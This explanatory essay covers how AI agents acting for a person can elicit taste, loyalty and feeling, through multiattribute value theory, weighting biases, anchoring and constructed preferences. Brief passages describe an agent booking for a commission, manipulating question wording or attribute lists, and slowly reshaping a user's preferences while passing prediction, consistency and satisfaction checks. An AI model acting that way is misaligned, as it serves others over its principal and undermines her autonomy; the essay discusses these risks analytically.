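# Eliciting Hard-to-Quantify Preferences for Agents That Act on a Person's Behalf

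## Delegated choices and the preferences that resist numbers

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants in enough detail that somebody else can choose for them. Doctors do it when a treatment trades length of life against comfort. Estate agents, wedding planners and anyone who buys a present on a friend's behalf do it too. Some of what the chooser needs is easy to learn, such as a budget, a date or an allergy. Things people care about but seldom put in figures are harder to learn, such as whether a room feels right or what they owe to an old friend.

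Software has also begun to make choices on people's behalf. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes a possible shift from using tools to "delegating outcomes". A search engine or a chatbot leaves the user to decide and act, while an AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps and carries them out across several services, sometimes including payment. The agent may have to judge when to act, when to ask for confirmation and how to balance competing objectives. To balance them well, it needs to know a good deal about the person.

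### A birthday dinner

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book a twelve-person dinner for her father's seventieth birthday. Two restaurants have a table. One belongs to a friend of hers, has a plain room and would cost $1,800. The other belongs to a stranger, has a better room and would cost $1,200. The food is good at both, in different styles. The family also held her late mother's last birthday at the friend's restaurant.

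The stranger's restaurant is better on both price and room, so an agent that compares only the two listings will book it. But the right booking depends on the friend, the memory, and how much this woman minds a plain room, none of which is in the listings.

The task is ordinary for current software. Google's AI Mode has handled restaurant reservations for US users since November 2025, and ChatGPT gained table booking through Yelp in August 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*).

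### The basic terms

The woman is the *principal*, the person for whom an agent acts. A *delegated agent* is a person or AI system that makes or carries out choices for a principal. A human assistant given the same errand would face the same problem.

A *preference* is a ranking of options. A person prefers one dinner to another if, all things considered, she would rather have the first. A *utility* is a number that represents an option's place in her ranking, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. Utilities of 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as utilities of 200 and 1, so the size of the gap means nothing without further assumptions.

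An *attribute* is a feature of an option that she cares about, such as the price, the room, the food or who owns the place. A *tradeoff* is the amount of one attribute she would give up to get more of another. Money makes tradeoffs easy to see. Suppose she would book her friend's restaurant if it cost $1,500 but not if it cost $1,700, while the stranger's stays at $1,200. Then the friend and the memory are together worth between $300 and $500 to her, after allowing for the worse room and any difference in food. She has probably never worked out this figure, but the agent's decision depends on it. If the friend's restaurant costs $1,800, the agent should book the stranger's, but if the figure were $700, it should book the friend's.

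*Elicitation* is any procedure for finding out what a person prefers, through questions, ratings, choices or conversation. It can draw on a *stated preference*, which is what she says she wants, or a *revealed preference*, which is what her choices imply she wants. Both can mislead. She may say that money is no object for her father's seventieth and then wince at the bill. Her past bookings may show nine dinners at the friend's restaurant, but they don't show whether she went out of loyalty, because she likes the food or because it is a short walk home.

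People who build AI agents draw nearly the same line. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of agents that use large language models and adapt to individual users, separate explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which the system infers from behaviour or context. Explicit signals tell the system a lot but are sparse, so designers often fall back on the implicit kind. The survey also gives a compact formal picture. An agent picks its action *a* by a rule

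π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*),

where *s* is the situation (two free tables, two prices), *h* is the agent's own working memory, and *p* is its representation of the user's preferences. The agent has to build *p* from data about the user: her history, her instructions, her reactions so far. It then aims for the course of action with the highest expected score from that user's feedback. Errors can enter in two places. The agent's picture of her can be wrong, and the feedback can be a poor measure of what she cares about, in which case an agent with a high score may still be serving her badly.

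In what follows, *loyalty* means the principal's loyalty to other people and to places, such as this woman's loyalty to her friend. The agent's loyalty to the principal is a separate matter, which the Competition and Markets Authority discusses as the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". An agent that books the stranger's restaurant because the stranger pays a commission is disloyal to the woman. A loyal agent might still book it because it never learned about the friend, who would be just as hurt.

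### How far people let AI choose for them

Surveys on delegation show how much stated and revealed preferences can differ. In a June 2026 survey of 7,675 US adults cited by Channel V Media, a New York public relations firm, 40% said they would hand at least one everyday task to an AI agent, but 8% were using one. Even the 40% is weaker evidence of willingness to delegate than it seems. As Rijo points out, it counts anyone who picked a single item from a list, and the most popular item, booking a restaurant, drew only 12%.

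Stated preferences also conflict. Signicat, a Norwegian digital identity company, reported in November 2026 that 69% of European consumers were uncomfortable letting AI make purchases for them. Only 19% would trust it with a small purchase and 8% with a large one (Gibson, 2026, *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf*). The sample was 4,050 adult account holders in nine countries who had applied for a financial product in the past year, according to a Chinese-language news report (商傳媒, 2026, *歐洲最新調查：近七成消費者拒絕AI代客結帳*). A few months earlier, the marketing agency Croud surveyed more than 2,000 US consumers and found, by contrast, that 69% would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction themselves (ConsumerAffairs, 2026, *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them*).

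Americans and Europeans may differ, but probably not by that much, and the questions differ more. Someone can dislike the general idea of AI making purchases and still be glad to have it reorder dishwasher tablets. Each result also suits the firm that paid for it, since Signicat sells identity checks and Croud sells marketing.

Accenture, a consultancy with its own interest in the subject, asked 25,590 consumers in 16 countries about different degrees of delegation separately (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026, *Talk to my AI agent*). Of these, 74% would have an agent carry out a specific task on instruction, such as renewing a subscription. Only 32% would let the agent make the choice within set limits, with their approval before payment, and 9% would let it also complete the purchase alone.

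### Why taste, loyalty and feeling are hard to quantify

Wright and colleagues found that people delegate even complex decisions that feel like a hassle, but keep simple ones that touch on identity, relationships or self-expression. Difficulty therefore does not seem to determine which choices people keep. The same person might delegate restocking groceries but refuse to give up a weekly visit to the farmers' market. This is awkward for agent designers because an agent often has the least information about the choices people keep.

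Taste is hard to describe. One of Accenture's interviewees, in Hong Kong, would happily let an agent buy plane tickets but wanted to pick the hotel room himself or herself, because of "the view, the position, the feel of the room". An agent can look up the view and the position. "Feel" is also a real attribute, and the interviewee could presumably recognise a room with the right feel on walking in, but the word gives an agent almost nothing to search for. The birthday dinner raises the same problem. A "plain" restaurant could have white walls and good light, or strip lighting and a view of the car park, and the woman might love the first and hate the second. Other diners' ratings help only if those diners share her taste.

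She can easily explain her loyalty by saying that he is her friend and she wants to give him the business, but she resists putting a price on it. If an agent asks how much money it would take for her to hold the party elsewhere, she may find the question insulting, and the agent can learn something true about the friendship from her refusal to answer. Yet she still has a limit, and would not pay $18,000 for the same dinner. That limit also depends on circumstances other than the restaurants themselves, such as whether she ate at his last week, whether he is struggling to stay open, and whether he would find out.

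Brand loyalty is a poor guide to this. In the Accenture survey, 37% of consumers who habitually bought the same few brands would let an agent switch them to a better fit. Much brand loyalty may be habit or a way to save effort, and an agent that saves the effort removes that reason for loyalty. An agent can't replace the woman's tie to her friend in the same way.

Some preferences depend on feelings that a person can only predict. The value of the family memory depends on how she and her father will feel on the night. The room where they celebrated her mother's last birthday could make the evening warmer, or it could leave her father silent through the main course. If she predicts wrongly, even an agent that records her prediction perfectly will base the booking on her mistake.

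These attributes also affect one another. She may have grown fond of the plain room because of the memory, and think better of the food because her friend cooked it. An agent that scores room, food, friend and memory separately and adds up the results could count the same affection several times. Choosing may also have value in itself. Wright and colleagues note that some people make a decision themselves rather than delegate it because the search is part of the pleasure, and a daughter might want to have picked the place herself.

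### What counts as getting it right

If a person's preferences can't be measured directly, an agent's model of its principal has to be checked indirectly. The discussion below uses three checks: prediction, consistency and satisfaction.

*Prediction* tests whether the learned preferences forecast choices that the person later makes for herself. It is easy to score, but the score can mislead. If she goes to her friend's restaurant 16 times out of 20, an agent that always predicts that restaurant is right 80% of the time without understanding her preferences. An agent that gets 17 of the 20 choices right scores 85%, which is only slightly better. The informative cases are the four evenings when she went somewhere else.

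*Consistency* means that the procedure gets the same answer from equivalent questions. The agent could pencil in the stranger's restaurant and ask whether she would pay $600 more to move the party to her friend's, or pencil in the friend's and ask whether she would move to the stranger's to save $600. Both questions compare the same two dinners at the same prices. If she would say no to each, the booking depends on which restaurant the agent pencilled in first. This can easily happen when people form a preference while answering, which researchers call a constructed preference.

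*Satisfaction* is how she feels about the choice afterwards. Xu and colleagues argue that evaluations of personalised agents must cover user satisfaction and long-term effectiveness as well as correctness, which is hard to dispute for a birthday dinner. But she attends only one of the two dinners, so she cannot compare them. Her answer also depends on when someone asks her. She might be delighted with the stranger's restaurant on the night and regret it a month later, when her friend hears about it.

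The tests can disagree. Suppose she has always booked her friend's restaurant out of guilt and always come home annoyed. An agent that books it again passes the prediction test but fails the satisfaction test. Now suppose she once wrote down the rule "never spend more than $1,300 on a dinner". An agent that follows the rule will give the same answer however the question is phrased, so it passes the consistency test, but it will book the stranger's restaurant even if she would have dropped the rule on hearing her friend's name. Or suppose the agent books the stranger's restaurant against everything in her history, and she has a wonderful evening. It failed to predict her choice and may have served her better than she would have served herself, though it may also have been lucky.

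The best test of whether an agent understands a person's preferences depends on the kind of choice. Predicting what she will buy works well for weekly groceries, because there is plenty of data and mistakes do little harm. Her seventieth birthday happens only once, so there is no series of similar choices to predict, and the agent learns whether she is satisfied too late to change the booking. If what she says she wants conflicts with what she has chosen in the past, the agent has good reason to ask her before it books.

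### Manipulability

An accurate elicitation procedure can still be easy to manipulate. *Manipulability* here means how easily someone can change the learned preference without giving the person a reason they would endorse. The manipulator may be the agent, a third party such as a restaurant, or whoever words the question.

The clause about reasons matters because people welcome many kinds of influence. If the agent tells the woman that her friend will be abroad on the night, she may switch to the stranger's restaurant and be grateful for the information. If it asks "Do you want to spend $600 on doing someone a favour?", she may also switch, though she has learned nothing new about either dinner. A rough check is to explain to her afterwards how the question influenced her and see whether she stands by her choice. A more exact check is to hold the facts fixed, vary the wording and record how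 much the learned figure changes. If the friend and the memory are valued at a net $700 under one wording and $300 under another, whoever chooses the wording also determines which restaurant the agent books.

The definition has borderline cases. For example, a flattering photograph of the stranger's dining room gives her some real information about the room but also influences her in ways she might not endorse.

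Manipulability needs its own measure because the accuracy tests can miss it. Suppose that over a year of suggestions, the agent gradually talks her out of her attachment to her friend's restaurant. This is a *preference shift*, a change that the agent or the elicitation causes in what a person wants. By the end she chooses other restaurants, as the agent predicts. She gives the same answer however anyone asks, and she enjoys her dinners. The agent passes the tests of prediction, consistency and satisfaction, even though it created the preference being tested. This could happen in the design that Xu and colleagues describe, where the agent's actions shape later interactions, which then refine its picture of the user. *Agentic AI and consumers* warns that finer and more persistent personalisation could make steering less visible to the people it affects.

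## Turning tradeoffs into weights with decision analysis

Decision analysis is a family of methods that split a hard choice into smaller judgments and combine them arithmetically. Governments and companies have used it for energy policy, transport plans and health services. The standard version for choices with competing aims is *multiattribute value theory*, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976. A human analyst normally asks for the judgments, but an AI agent planning the birthday dinner could do so too.

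### From objectives to a score

The procedure starts with the person's objectives, as Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) explain in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*. The woman might want to keep the cost reasonable, seat her father in a pleasant room and give her friend the business. Each objective needs an attribute with a range from the worst level under consideration to the best. Suppose the agent considers prices from $2,000 down to $1,000 and asks her to rate rooms from 0 to 100. The third attribute is whether the dinner is at her friend's place, so it has only two levels. It also covers the family memory, because she can't have one without the other.

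The agent then uses a *value function* to put each attribute on a common scale, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. The simplest value function is a straight line. If the worst price is $2,000 and the best is $1,000, then $1,800 is a fifth of the way from worst to best, so it gets 0.2, and $1,200 gets 0.8.

A straight line is accurate only if saving $100 matters equally at every price. Analysts often check this by *midvalue splitting*. They ask her for the price where she would give up as much of something else to come down from $2,000 to that price as to go from that price down to $1,000. If she names $1,500, the line is straight. If she names $1,700, because the most expensive dinners especially worry her, then $1,700 gets a value of 0.5 and the line bends. Splitting each half again gives the prices with values of 0.25 and 0.75.

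Next come the weights, and then the sum:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ).

Here *xᵢ* is the option's level on attribute *i*, *vᵢ* converts that level to the 0-to-1 scale, and *wᵢ* is the attribute's *weight*. The option with the highest V ranks first. Analysts usually divide the weights by their total so that they add up to one, which doesn't change the ranking. Finally, the agent checks the result by asking her extra questions whose answers the weights imply, or by showing her the scores.

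A weight measures how much a change across an attribute's stated range matters relative to changes in other attributes. This is narrower than what people usually mean by importance. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), Pöyhönen imagines choosing a job with salary as the most important goal, yet she would not take an otherwise worse job for ten Finnish marks more. The claim that salary matters most has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much the salaries differ.

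### When the parts can't be added

Adding up an option's scores on each attribute is valid only if the person's preferences meet certain conditions. One is *mutual preferential independence*, which means that her ranking of levels on some attributes doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Another is *difference independence*, which means that a given change in one attribute matters to her by the same amount whatever the levels of the others.

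The dinner could easily violate both conditions. Suppose the friend offers to redecorate his restaurant, which would raise its room score from 40 to 80. An additive model adds the same number of points for this improvement at either restaurant. But she might welcome a nicer room at the stranger's restaurant and want her friend's left as it was on her mother's last birthday. No set of weights could then represent her preferences, because a better room should raise the stranger's total score and lower her friend's.

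Sun and colleagues mention multiplicative models as an alternative for such cases. An agent could also merge the room and the friend into one attribute and have her rate each restaurant as a whole, but it would lose the separate weights. According to Pöyhönen, the independence condition often fails in practice and analysts mostly don't check it. The figures below assume the condition holds.

### Four ways to ask for a weight

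With a *direct importance rating*, the agent asks how important price, room and friend are, perhaps as points out of 100. The question is quick and easy to answer, but the agent can ask it without mentioning the ranges.

*Swing weighting* builds the range of each attribute into its weight. The agent describes a dinner with every attribute at its worst level, a $2,000 bill in a room rated 0 at a stranger's restaurant, and asks the person which attribute she would first move to its best level. That swing gets 100 points, and she rates the others against it. A related method, SMART (the Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique), starts by giving the least important attribute 10 points and works upwards.

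In *tradeoff matching*, she compares two imaginary dinners that differ in two attributes and adjusts one dinner until she likes both equally. For example, if she is indifferent between a $1,000 dinner at a stranger's and a $1,600 dinner in an equally good room at her friend's, the $600 difference is 0.6 of the price range, so the weight on choosing her friend is 0.6 times the weight on price.

*Pricing out* converts every attribute directly into money. The agent asks how much more she would pay to eat at her friend's restaurant than at an identical one with a different owner. The answer is easy to use, but she is more likely to refuse this question than the other three.

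### The birthday dinner in points

Suppose she uses swing weighting and gives 100 points to price, 60 to the room and 60 to her friend. Her friend's room scores 40 and the stranger's scores 80.

| Attribute | Range, worst to best | Swing | Friend's restaurant | Stranger's restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $2,000 to $1,000 | 100 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 |
| Room | 0 to 100 | 60 | 0.4 × 60 = 24 | 0.8 × 60 = 48 |
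| Friend's place | no to yes | 60 | 1 × 60 = 60 | 0 × 60 = 0 |
| Total | | | 104 | 128 |

The agent should book the stranger's restaurant. The table also implies a dollar value for the friendship. Since 100 points cover $1,000, each point is worth $10, and the friendship's 60 points are worth $600. The choice would change only if she valued the friendship at more than $840, which is the $600 difference in the bill plus $240 for the better room.

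Suppose the agent finds a third restaurant that charges $3,000 and makes that the worst price on the scale. A price of $1,800 now gets 0.6 and $1,200 gets 0.9. If she leaves her ratings at 100, 60 and 60, the friend's restaurant scores 60 + 24 + 60 = 144 and the stranger's scores 90 + 48 = 138. The agent now books the friend's restaurant instead of the stranger's, even though her preferences and the two dinners are the same as before.

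Her mistake was leaving the price swing at 100 points when it now covers $2,000. Each point is now worth $20, which raises the value of the friendship from $600 to $1,200. She should have doubled the points for the price swing to 200. The totals would then be 204 and 228, with the stranger's still ahead by 24 points.

### Ranges that people ignore

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the attributes' ranges and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. The error was smaller when the researchers inferred weights by regression, a statistical fit to people's judgments, than when people stated the ratios between weights directly.

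*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of eliciting weights: direct importance ratings, swing weighting and tradeoff matching. As Baron describes the design in *Measuring value tradeoffs* (2000), people weighed a salary difference of $25,000 to $35,000 against a holiday difference of either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25 days. Doubling the holiday range should have doubled its weight relative to salary. With direct ratings, the relative weight did not rise at all. Swing weighting and tradeoff matching came closer, but Fischer found that both still fell short of doubling.

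Baron treats this as one case of a wider tendency to give the same answer whatever the quantity. In a study by Jones-Lee and colleagues, people would pay on average only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. If they would pay $100 for the smaller cut and $120 for the larger, the price of each 1-in-100,000 reduction is $25 for the smaller cut and $10 for the larger, and an analyst has no good reason to prefer either figure.

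Once the agent knows that her 100 points applied to a $1,000 price range, it can rescale the weight when the range changes, without asking her again. Rescaling won't correct a first answer that was wrong. If she would have said 100, 60 and 60 for any price range, her answer shows little more than the order of her concerns.

To reduce the insensitivity further, Baron and Greene fixed neither range and asked people to name two intervals that mattered equally, such as an amount of tax and a percentage loss of new parkland. This worked better than fixing one interval and asking for the other. The agent could likewise ask her to name a saving and an improvement in the room that would please her equally.

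The size of the total bill can also distort a tradeoff. Baron asked 53 people, mostly students, about buying a CD player or a television at shops different distances away. Their answers implied that they would pay about $16 to save an hour's travel when buying a $90 CD player, but about $29 when buying a $270 television. An agent that learns from small purchases how she values her time may therefore misjudge what she would do when planning an $1,800 dinner.

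### Splitting an attribute

Whoever writes the list of attributes can also change the weights. Weber and colleagues reported in 1988 that an attribute receives more weight when the analyst splits it into parts. In the dinner example, the agent might ask separately about loyalty to the friend and the memory of her mother. If she gives each 45 points, they total 90, compared with 60 for the combined attribute. The friend's restaurant then wins 134 to 128.

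The shift might be legitimate, since the split could remind her of something she had overlooked. But an agent paid by the other restaurant could split "room" into light, noise and décor, and the extra points would favor that restaurant instead.

The evidence for a general *splitting bias* is less clear than that example suggests. Pöyhönen points out that the early experiments used students and drew their conclusions mainly from group averages, which may match no individual's opinion. In her experiment, splitting an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it, depending on the person and on how the list was arranged. An agent therefore can't correct for splitting by reducing the weights by a fixed percentage.

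She attributes this to people using numbers mainly to show rank order. Someone weighting four attributes might give 10, 20, 40 and 70 under SMART, which starts at 10, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 under swing weighting, which starts at 100. The order is the same, but once each number is divided by the total, the top attribute has 50% of the weight under SMART and 29% under swing weighting. Adding a fifth attribute changes all the shares again.

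*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) proposes a different mechanism, in which people start by dividing the weight equally within each group of attributes and then adjust too little. Employees of an electric utility weighted environmental and economic attributes twice, once in groups and once as a single list. Their answers fitted the theory, and Jacobi and Hobbs used their model to estimate what the weights would have been without the bias. A correction like this needs two sets of answers from each person, and its accuracy depends on the assumption about where people start.

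### Objectives people fail to list

An attribute that nobody mentions has a weight of zero. Suppose her father is hard of hearing and she forgets to list quietness, which would have had a swing weight of 40. If her friend's restaurant scores 0.9 for quietness and the stranger's scores 0.2, including it adds 36 points to the friend's total and 8 to the stranger's. The friend's restaurant then wins 140 to 136.

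People often overlook objectives that matter to them, even in decisions they take seriously. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme. The students then ticked the relevant items on a prepared list of 28 objectives and marked which ones matched their own. The 62 students who completed the task ticked an average of 13.6 objectives, of which 7.6 had not been on their own lists. Of the 62, 71% had missed at least one objective that they then ranked in their top five.

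The researchers suspected that students might overrate objectives they had come up with themselves, so in a second study they waited a week before asking 70 executive MBA students for rankings. Of these students, 35% had not listed the objective they ranked first. In a third study, 28 students had a week to think about a summer internship they were about to choose, with a reminder halfway through. They still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

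Some of this gap may come from the checklist itself. People may tick a reasonable-sounding objective that would never have affected their choice, or start to care about it because they have just read it. In their third study, Bond and colleagues had students rate a bogus objective, the chance to mentor other employees, and it averaged only 2.9. So the students weren't approving everything they were shown, though plausible objectives could still have influenced them more subtly.

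Asking people again can help them list objectives they missed, but the wording matters a great deal. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts. A plain request to review the list produced an average of 0.55 more objectives. Telling students that people usually miss more than half of their important objectives, and that further thought helps, produced 2.77 more. Adding a target of at least three, six or nine more objectives raised this to 3.08, 3.90 and 4.87, respectively. Across all the prompts, students rated the additions about as important as their original objectives.

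Seeing examples can make people overlook more of their own objectives. In another of their experiments, 158 students listed objectives for choosing an MBA, some of them after seeing four samples. Students who saw the samples missed an average of 10.8 objectives that they later ticked, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. Students given category headings listed more objectives but missed as many as those with no help.

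An agent that opens by asking "Do you care about price, cuisine or parking?" may therefore make the user's own list of priorities worse. It would do better to let her finish her list, tell her that most people leave out about half of what matters to them, ask for several more items and only then show a checklist. An agent could also steer her by showing the checklist first.

### Starting numbers

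Even with a full list and fixed ranges, the first number mentioned can shift people's answers towards it, an effect called *anchoring*. Sun and colleagues tested this on midvalue splitting with 320 people in six European countries, who imagined renting a flat. Monthly rents ran from €700 to €1,500 and commutes from 5 to 20 kilometres. Before naming their own halfway rent, one group answered questions about €860 and €1,020, and another about €1,340 and €1,180.

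On average, the low-number group put the halfway rent 42% of the way up the range and the high-number group put it at 49%, a difference of about €56 over the full €800 range. For commuting distance, the figures were 40% and 45%.

The shift also appeared in the final scores. Participants had earlier described a flat that they liked exactly as much as two others, and by design its correct score was 0.5. The value functions gave it an average score of 0.52 in the low-number group and 0.59 in the high-number group, where 82% of people had a score above 0.5.

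Sun and colleagues tried two corrections. Suggesting no starting number brought the average score to 0.54, and suggesting both a low number and a high one brought it to 0.54 or 0.56, depending on the order. They judge both corrections effective, and both did reduce the effect of the high numbers, but the group with no starting number was hard to tell apart from the low-number group. The average with no starting number was also still above 0.5, so something besides anchoring was distorting the scores.

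Checking one set of answers for consistency doesn't remove this bias. Participants could revise their halfway point if it clashed with their other answers, but the difference between the groups remained. Sun and colleagues explain that an anchor can shift the whole curve, leaving the answers consistent with each other. To find the bias, the agent would have to ask again from a different starting point.

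Anchoring can also bias weights. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) found different degrees of anchoring in SMART and swing weighting when university students chose a means of transport. The anchor is less visible in tradeoff matching, where it is the attribute the agent picks to compare with all the others. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) found in a study of 336 participants that this choice alone changes the weights. Comparing the other attributes with both the most and the least important one reduced the bias.

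### How far the methods agree

If people had stable weights, different ways of asking for them should give similar answers. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States by four methods: stated ratios, swing weighting, tradeoff matching and pricing out. Tradeoff matching produced the least consistent answers. Pricing out disagreed most with the other methods, yet its weights came closest to those of managers at the Department of Energy. The researchers recommended using tradeoff matching and pricing out together, with an analyst working through the tradeoff questions interactively.

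Checking weights against experts' judgments makes sense when choosing a waste site, but it doesn't help with planning a birthday dinner, because the only expert is the woman whose weights are in doubt.

A later study, *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997), compared five methods on a more personal choice. It recruited 407 people online, mostly students, who named three jobs relevant to their own situation and chose two to five attributes that mattered to them. Each person then used direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, tradeoff matching and the Analytic Hierarchy Process. In the last, people compare attributes in pairs using phrases such as "strongly more important", each of which stands for a number.

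All five methods put the same job first for 69% of participants, which is fairly reassuring, but for the rest the top job depended on the method. Direct rating, swing weighting and tradeoff matching gave similar weights on average, while the other two methods spread the weights further apart. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten.

The verbal scale shows a risk for any agent that works from conversation. In the standard version, "strongly more important" stands for a ratio of 5, and in an alternative version it stands for 2.33. Participants chose the phrase about equally often under both (22% and 18% of the time), so the designer's conversion table largely determined the weights. If the woman says her friend matters far more than the room, an agent that turns this into a number is also using a conversion table, even if nobody has written it down.

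People's tradeoff answers also contradicted each other more when there were more attributes. On an index from 0 (perfect consistency) to 1, the answers averaged 0.15 with three attributes and 0.29 with five. Of the 373 people who did the tradeoff questions, 36 were perfectly consistent, and all 36 had said that every attribute mattered equally.

These experiments give better evidence about consistency than about accuracy. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked participants how well the scores reflected their opinions, and the methods did about equally well, but the researchers did not compare the weights with the jobs participants later took.

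### What an agent gains, and the cost

Decision analysis suits an AI agent mainly because the principal can read the result. From a table with three weights, the woman can see that the agent values her friendship at $600, and she can object. She couldn't do this if the preference were stored only in the parameters of a large model. The table also shows what would change the decision, so if she disagrees with the booking, she and the agent can find out whether the price, the room or the friend led to it.

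People can also resolve contradictions more easily when the numbers are visible. Baron recommends showing people where their answers conflict and letting them decide which to change. He reports that when he and his colleagues did this with judgments about health, people raised no serious objections, and different ways of measuring the same judgment agreed better afterwards. An agent could tell the woman that her answers imply two values for the friendship, $600 and $1,200, and ask which is closer. It would need to avoid presenting either as the mistake, since that would more or less make the choice for her.

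Whether software can replace a skilled analyst is less clear. Pöyhönen found early signs that people who learn how the method works show less bias, but her groups were small. She also doubted that such methods could describe preferences reliably without an analyst's help. A patient AI agent might provide some of that help at little cost. But it would also control the ranges, the list of attributes and the starting numbers, all of which can change the result.

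These methods also take time. Participants in the job experiment spent about 30 minutes on average, though that covered five methods, and some complained that the tradeoff questions were difficult. Sun and colleagues excluded 84 of the 404 people who finished the rental questionnaire, about a fifth, for giving impossible or identical midpoints. Half an hour is reasonable for choosing a job, but few people would spend it on a restaurant booking, especially if they had delegated the booking to avoid the bother.

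A shorter version may often be enough. In what Pöyhönen calls preference programming, people give a range for each weight instead of a single number, and narrow it only until one option clearly wins. In the dinner example, the friend's swing would have to exceed 84 points to change the booking. If the woman is sure it is between 40 and 80 and is happy with the other weights, the agent can stop there. If she says 70 to 100, one more question might settle it, such as whether she would pay $840 extra to eat at her friend's rather than in an identical room elsewhere. But that question gives her a number before she has thought of one herself.

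## Preferences formed by the question

When the agent asks the woman whether she would pay $840 extra to eat at her friend's restaurant, she may not have a preference until she hears the question. Since the 1970s, psychologists including Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff, John Payne and James Bettman have argued that people often lack a ready preference and build one from whatever the task draws their attention to. Decision analysis, by contrast, assumes that a person's weights already exist.

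*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) retells a story from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, and another calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler thought the research on preferences best fitted the third umpire's view.

The claim covers choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. It doesn't imply that people must work out whether they like coffee each time they are asked. To make a hard choice, a person might start from a number and adjust it, go by the most important attribute, ignore whatever the options have in common, or think of a new consideration that decides it. These shortcuts are reasonable, but which one a person uses depends on the question.

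People can also care strongly about something without having a dollar value in mind for it. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes a study in which people judged how serious a death from various causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, but the multiples were almost identical. A death from alcohol was rated at 0.91 times the first standard and 0.89 times the second, which implies a value of $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. People agreed closely on which deaths were worse, but the dollar values implied by their answers depended almost entirely on the standard they were given.

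### Noise, construction and no preference

Suppose the agent asks the woman several times over a month what the friend and the memory are worth to her, after allowing for the worse room. If she has a stable preference and reports it with some error, her answers might be $450, $520 and $480. Averaging them gives a good estimate, and a different type of question should produce about the same figure.

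If she builds the preference on the spot, her answers to one type of question might cluster around $300 and her answers to another around $700. Repeating one question will then give the agent a very precise estimate of the answers she gives to that question. If she has no preference at all, her answers to a single question could range from $100 to $900, or she might say she has no idea.

Some inconsistency is ordinary noise. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same gambles up to 14 times. One person always refused a gamble when the prize was 5 or 7 cents, always accepted it at 16 cents, and accepted more often as the prize rose between those amounts. Someone like this still has a usable preference, even though the point at which they switch from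 refusing to accepting is imprecise.

Having no preference is also different from being indifferent. If the woman liked the two dinners exactly equally, $20 off either bill should make her choose that dinner. If she still can't choose, she probably hasn't ranked the two dinners at all. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested that for some choices "there exists nothing to be maximized" because people's goals have no common measure.

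### The preference reversal experiment

The best-known evidence for construction comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

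In the first experiment, 173 male students looked at 12 such pairs and picked the bet they would rather play in each. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the results for six pairs that had no bets in common, and the results for the other six were almost the same. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. In 42.5% of all cases a student chose the safer bet and then asked more for the long shot. The opposite reversal occurred in only 3.1%. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet.

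No single ranking can produce this pattern. If a student prefers the safer bet, he ranks it above the long shot. But if he would need $6 to give up the long shot and $4 to give up the safer bet, then the long shot is worth $6 to him and the safer bet $4, so he must rank the long shot above the safer bet.

Carelessness doesn't explain it either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student has one true preference and sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. If *p* is the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, fitting the model to the first experiment requires *p*(1 − *p*) to equal 0.295, which is impossible because this product can't exceed 0.25. Students who reversed also felt as strongly about their choices as those who didn't.

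Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the experiment with 14 students who played the bets for money. The students answered everything three times and were reminded of their earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed whenever they had chosen the safer bet, and five others sometimes did.

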